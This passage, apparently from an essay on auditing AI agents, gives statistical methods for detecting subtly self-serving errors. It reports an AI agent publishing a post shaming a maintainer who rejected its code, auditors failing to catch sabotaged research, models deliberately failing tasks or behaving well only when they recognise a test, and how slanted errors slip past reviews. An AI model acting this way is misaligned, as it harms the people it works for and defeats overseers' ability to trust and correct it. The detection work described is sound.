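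Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3.4 million posts and used a cheap language model to discard about 95% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining 183,420 on a scale up to 9. To score 5, a post had to show clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, and a mundane explanation had to be less plausible than one related to scheming. The researchers told the model to "default to mundane error" when in doubt. After merging duplicates and removing experiments, they counted 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

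Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In that incident, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code submitted by an AI agent, and the agent then wrote and published a blog post shaming him. Random errors would be unlikely to produce that, because the steps fit together and serve one purpose. Most incidents were much less clear, and 516 of the 698 scored 5.

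Defaulting to error is sensible when judging one post, since AI agents often malfunction. But when applied to thousands of posts, the rule discards the evidence of a small slant. If each slanted error has a plausible innocent explanation, all of them will score below 5, just as each of a manager's optimistic estimates can pass an accounting audit. The count of 698 may therefore include most of the flagrant cases that people posted but few of the subtle ones.

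The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts. Agreement between two human experts was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. But the experts used the same scoring guide as Claude, so this shows that people and the model apply the guide in similar ways, not how many doubtful posts really involved scheming.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues could look for a slant by rechecking the doubtful posts and counting the errors in each direction. The result would be hard to trust, though, because they searched for words about scheming or expressions of shock and fear. People are also more likely to post about an agent that seems to have disobeyed them than about one that failed in a dull way, so even random malfunctions would seem to lean towards disobedience.

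Changes over time are easier to interpret, since the default to error should affect each month about equally. Incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first month and the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. Part of the rise could still be due to more people letting agents delete files or publish posts.

Researchers can properly check auditors' verdicts only when they know the truth. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that human auditors with AI assistance did not distinguish sabotaged from honest research significantly better than chance.

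### Counting who benefits

An auditor can rarely tell the cause of an error from that error alone, so the most direct remedy is to record who gains from each one. The auditor can then run the sign test on the errors that help or hurt the model or its developer, leaving out those with no clear beneficiary.

She should settle the categories before she looks at the errors, or she may fit them to whatever pattern she sees. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a list of 88 types of agent error that the researchers finalized before judging began. The list included types they expected but hadn't yet seen, and ten never occurred. They also judged each step by what the agent knew at the time. The same rule would help an auditor who codes benefits, because a benefit that nobody could have foreseen is poor evidence of an aim.

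The cost is a great deal of judgement, which can itself be noisy or slanted, like any yardstick.

### Pooling failures across tasks

One task seldom produces enough errors for a sign test, so the auditor has to combine tasks. The number of errors available for each test then depends heavily on how broadly the auditor groups them. *ProbeAgent* (2026) sorted 961 agent failures into specific groups, such as agents that keep researching until the run ends and never create the requested file. The largest group contained 11 failures. It also sorted the same failures into eight broad categories, and the largest, for incomplete work, contained 264.

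With 11 failures, the sign test detects a slant only if at least 10 go the same way. If the true split were 60 to 40, as in version two, she would see 10 or more in the favoured direction only about 3% of the time. With 264 failures, she would detect the slant more than 80% of the time.

But the broad category mixes failures from 163 specific groups. If only a tenth of the groups are slanted and failures in the rest split evenly, the overall share falls from 60% to 51%, and she would need almost 20,000 failures to detect the slant. Slants in opposite directions could cancel out altogether. For example, the effects of ChatGPT's memory would cancel out if an auditor averaged over Democrats and Republicans. Pooling tasks is safer when the model could gain the same thing from each, even if the tasks otherwise have little in common.

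### Running the same task again

Resampling, or running the same task many times, can show how often a model misbehaves and also protect the user. In the 70/30 case, someone who takes the majority answer from nine runs will get the self-serving answer about 10% of the time instead of 30%. With 25 runs, that falls to about 2%.

Majority voting works only when the correct answer is more common than the wrong one. If the model gives the self-serving answer in 60% of runs, a majority vote over 25 runs will give that answer about 85% of the time. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging up to 32 answers reduced the variance but not the bias. They add that resampling is often impractical for agents, because an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't go back and try again.

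A majority vote also removes evidence. A developer who keeps only the winning answer won't learn that 30% of the runs were self-serving, so she should store and examine the minority answers.

The pattern of failures also doesn't reveal their cause. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) treats an agent as incapable of a task if it fails every run, and as capable but unreliable if it fails only some runs. This is reasonable for most failures, but a model that deliberately failed a task every time would look incapable, and the model in the 70/30 case would look unreliable.

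### Tasks with known answers

Tasks with known answers make clear what counts as an error. They are most useful in pairs that differ only in whether the model has something to gain. For example, an auditor could plant faults in a piece of work and ask a model to find them, telling it in one version that the work is its own and in the other that another model produced it. A model that is merely careless should miss about as many faults in each version. If the model misses 30% when told the work is its own and 20% when told it is another model's, the auditor needs about 290 faults in each version to detect the difference, or fewer if the same faults appear in both.

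In a related comparison, Graham and colleagues asked each model 20 questions in three ways, one neutral and two with an added cue that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, when they asked whether the model would quietly gain computing power or influence, they added either that the conversation was a safety evaluation or that it was off the record. They then separated the variation in answers that went with the cue from the variation that remained when the wording was the same. Where answers varied a lot, most of the variation was unrelated to the cue.

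Tests with known answers can fail because a model may recognise them and behave well until they are over. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give this as one reason for studying real incidents. Auditors can hide test tasks among ordinary work, but making the tasks realistic takes effort, and auditors can't reuse them for long if the answers might leak into training data. Developers also most need protection on tasks that nobody knows how to check, and good behaviour on checkable tasks is only indirect evidence of how a model will behave on those.

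### Making fewer ordinary errors

Improving a model's accuracy could make a slant easier to detect as well as reduce mistakes. If developers removed all the evenly split errors from version two, it would become version one, whose slant can be detected from about a fifth as many answers.

Training may not remove errors evenly, however. Suppose the graders are slower to notice errors that favour party A, so training removes half of those and seven eighths of the errors that favour B. Errors in A's favour fall from 12% of answers to 6% in version two, and those in B's favour fall from 8% to 1%. The model is wrong in 7% of its answers instead of 20%, but its slant has grown from 4 points to 5. Developers who tracked accuracy alone would report a great improvement, and users would have less reason to check the answers.

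Researchers test remedies on models they know to be misaligned, which they usually make by training an ordinary model on a narrow set of bad examples. Graham and colleagues found that such models are often very inconsistent. They asked GPT-4.1 who it was 20 times, and its answers were all compatible, while a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Over 175 questions, that version gave an average of about 2.4 incompatible positions per question, compared with 1.06 for ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An auditor who can catch a model like that may still miss one that is consistent, competent and slightly slanted.

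Graham and colleagues also tested models trained on economics answers with a left-wing or right-wing slant. Mixing an equal number of ordinary examples into the training data made these models as consistent as the original model. If the slant survives the mixing, researchers could add known amounts of random error to such a model's answers and measure how much it takes before auditors stop noticing the slant.
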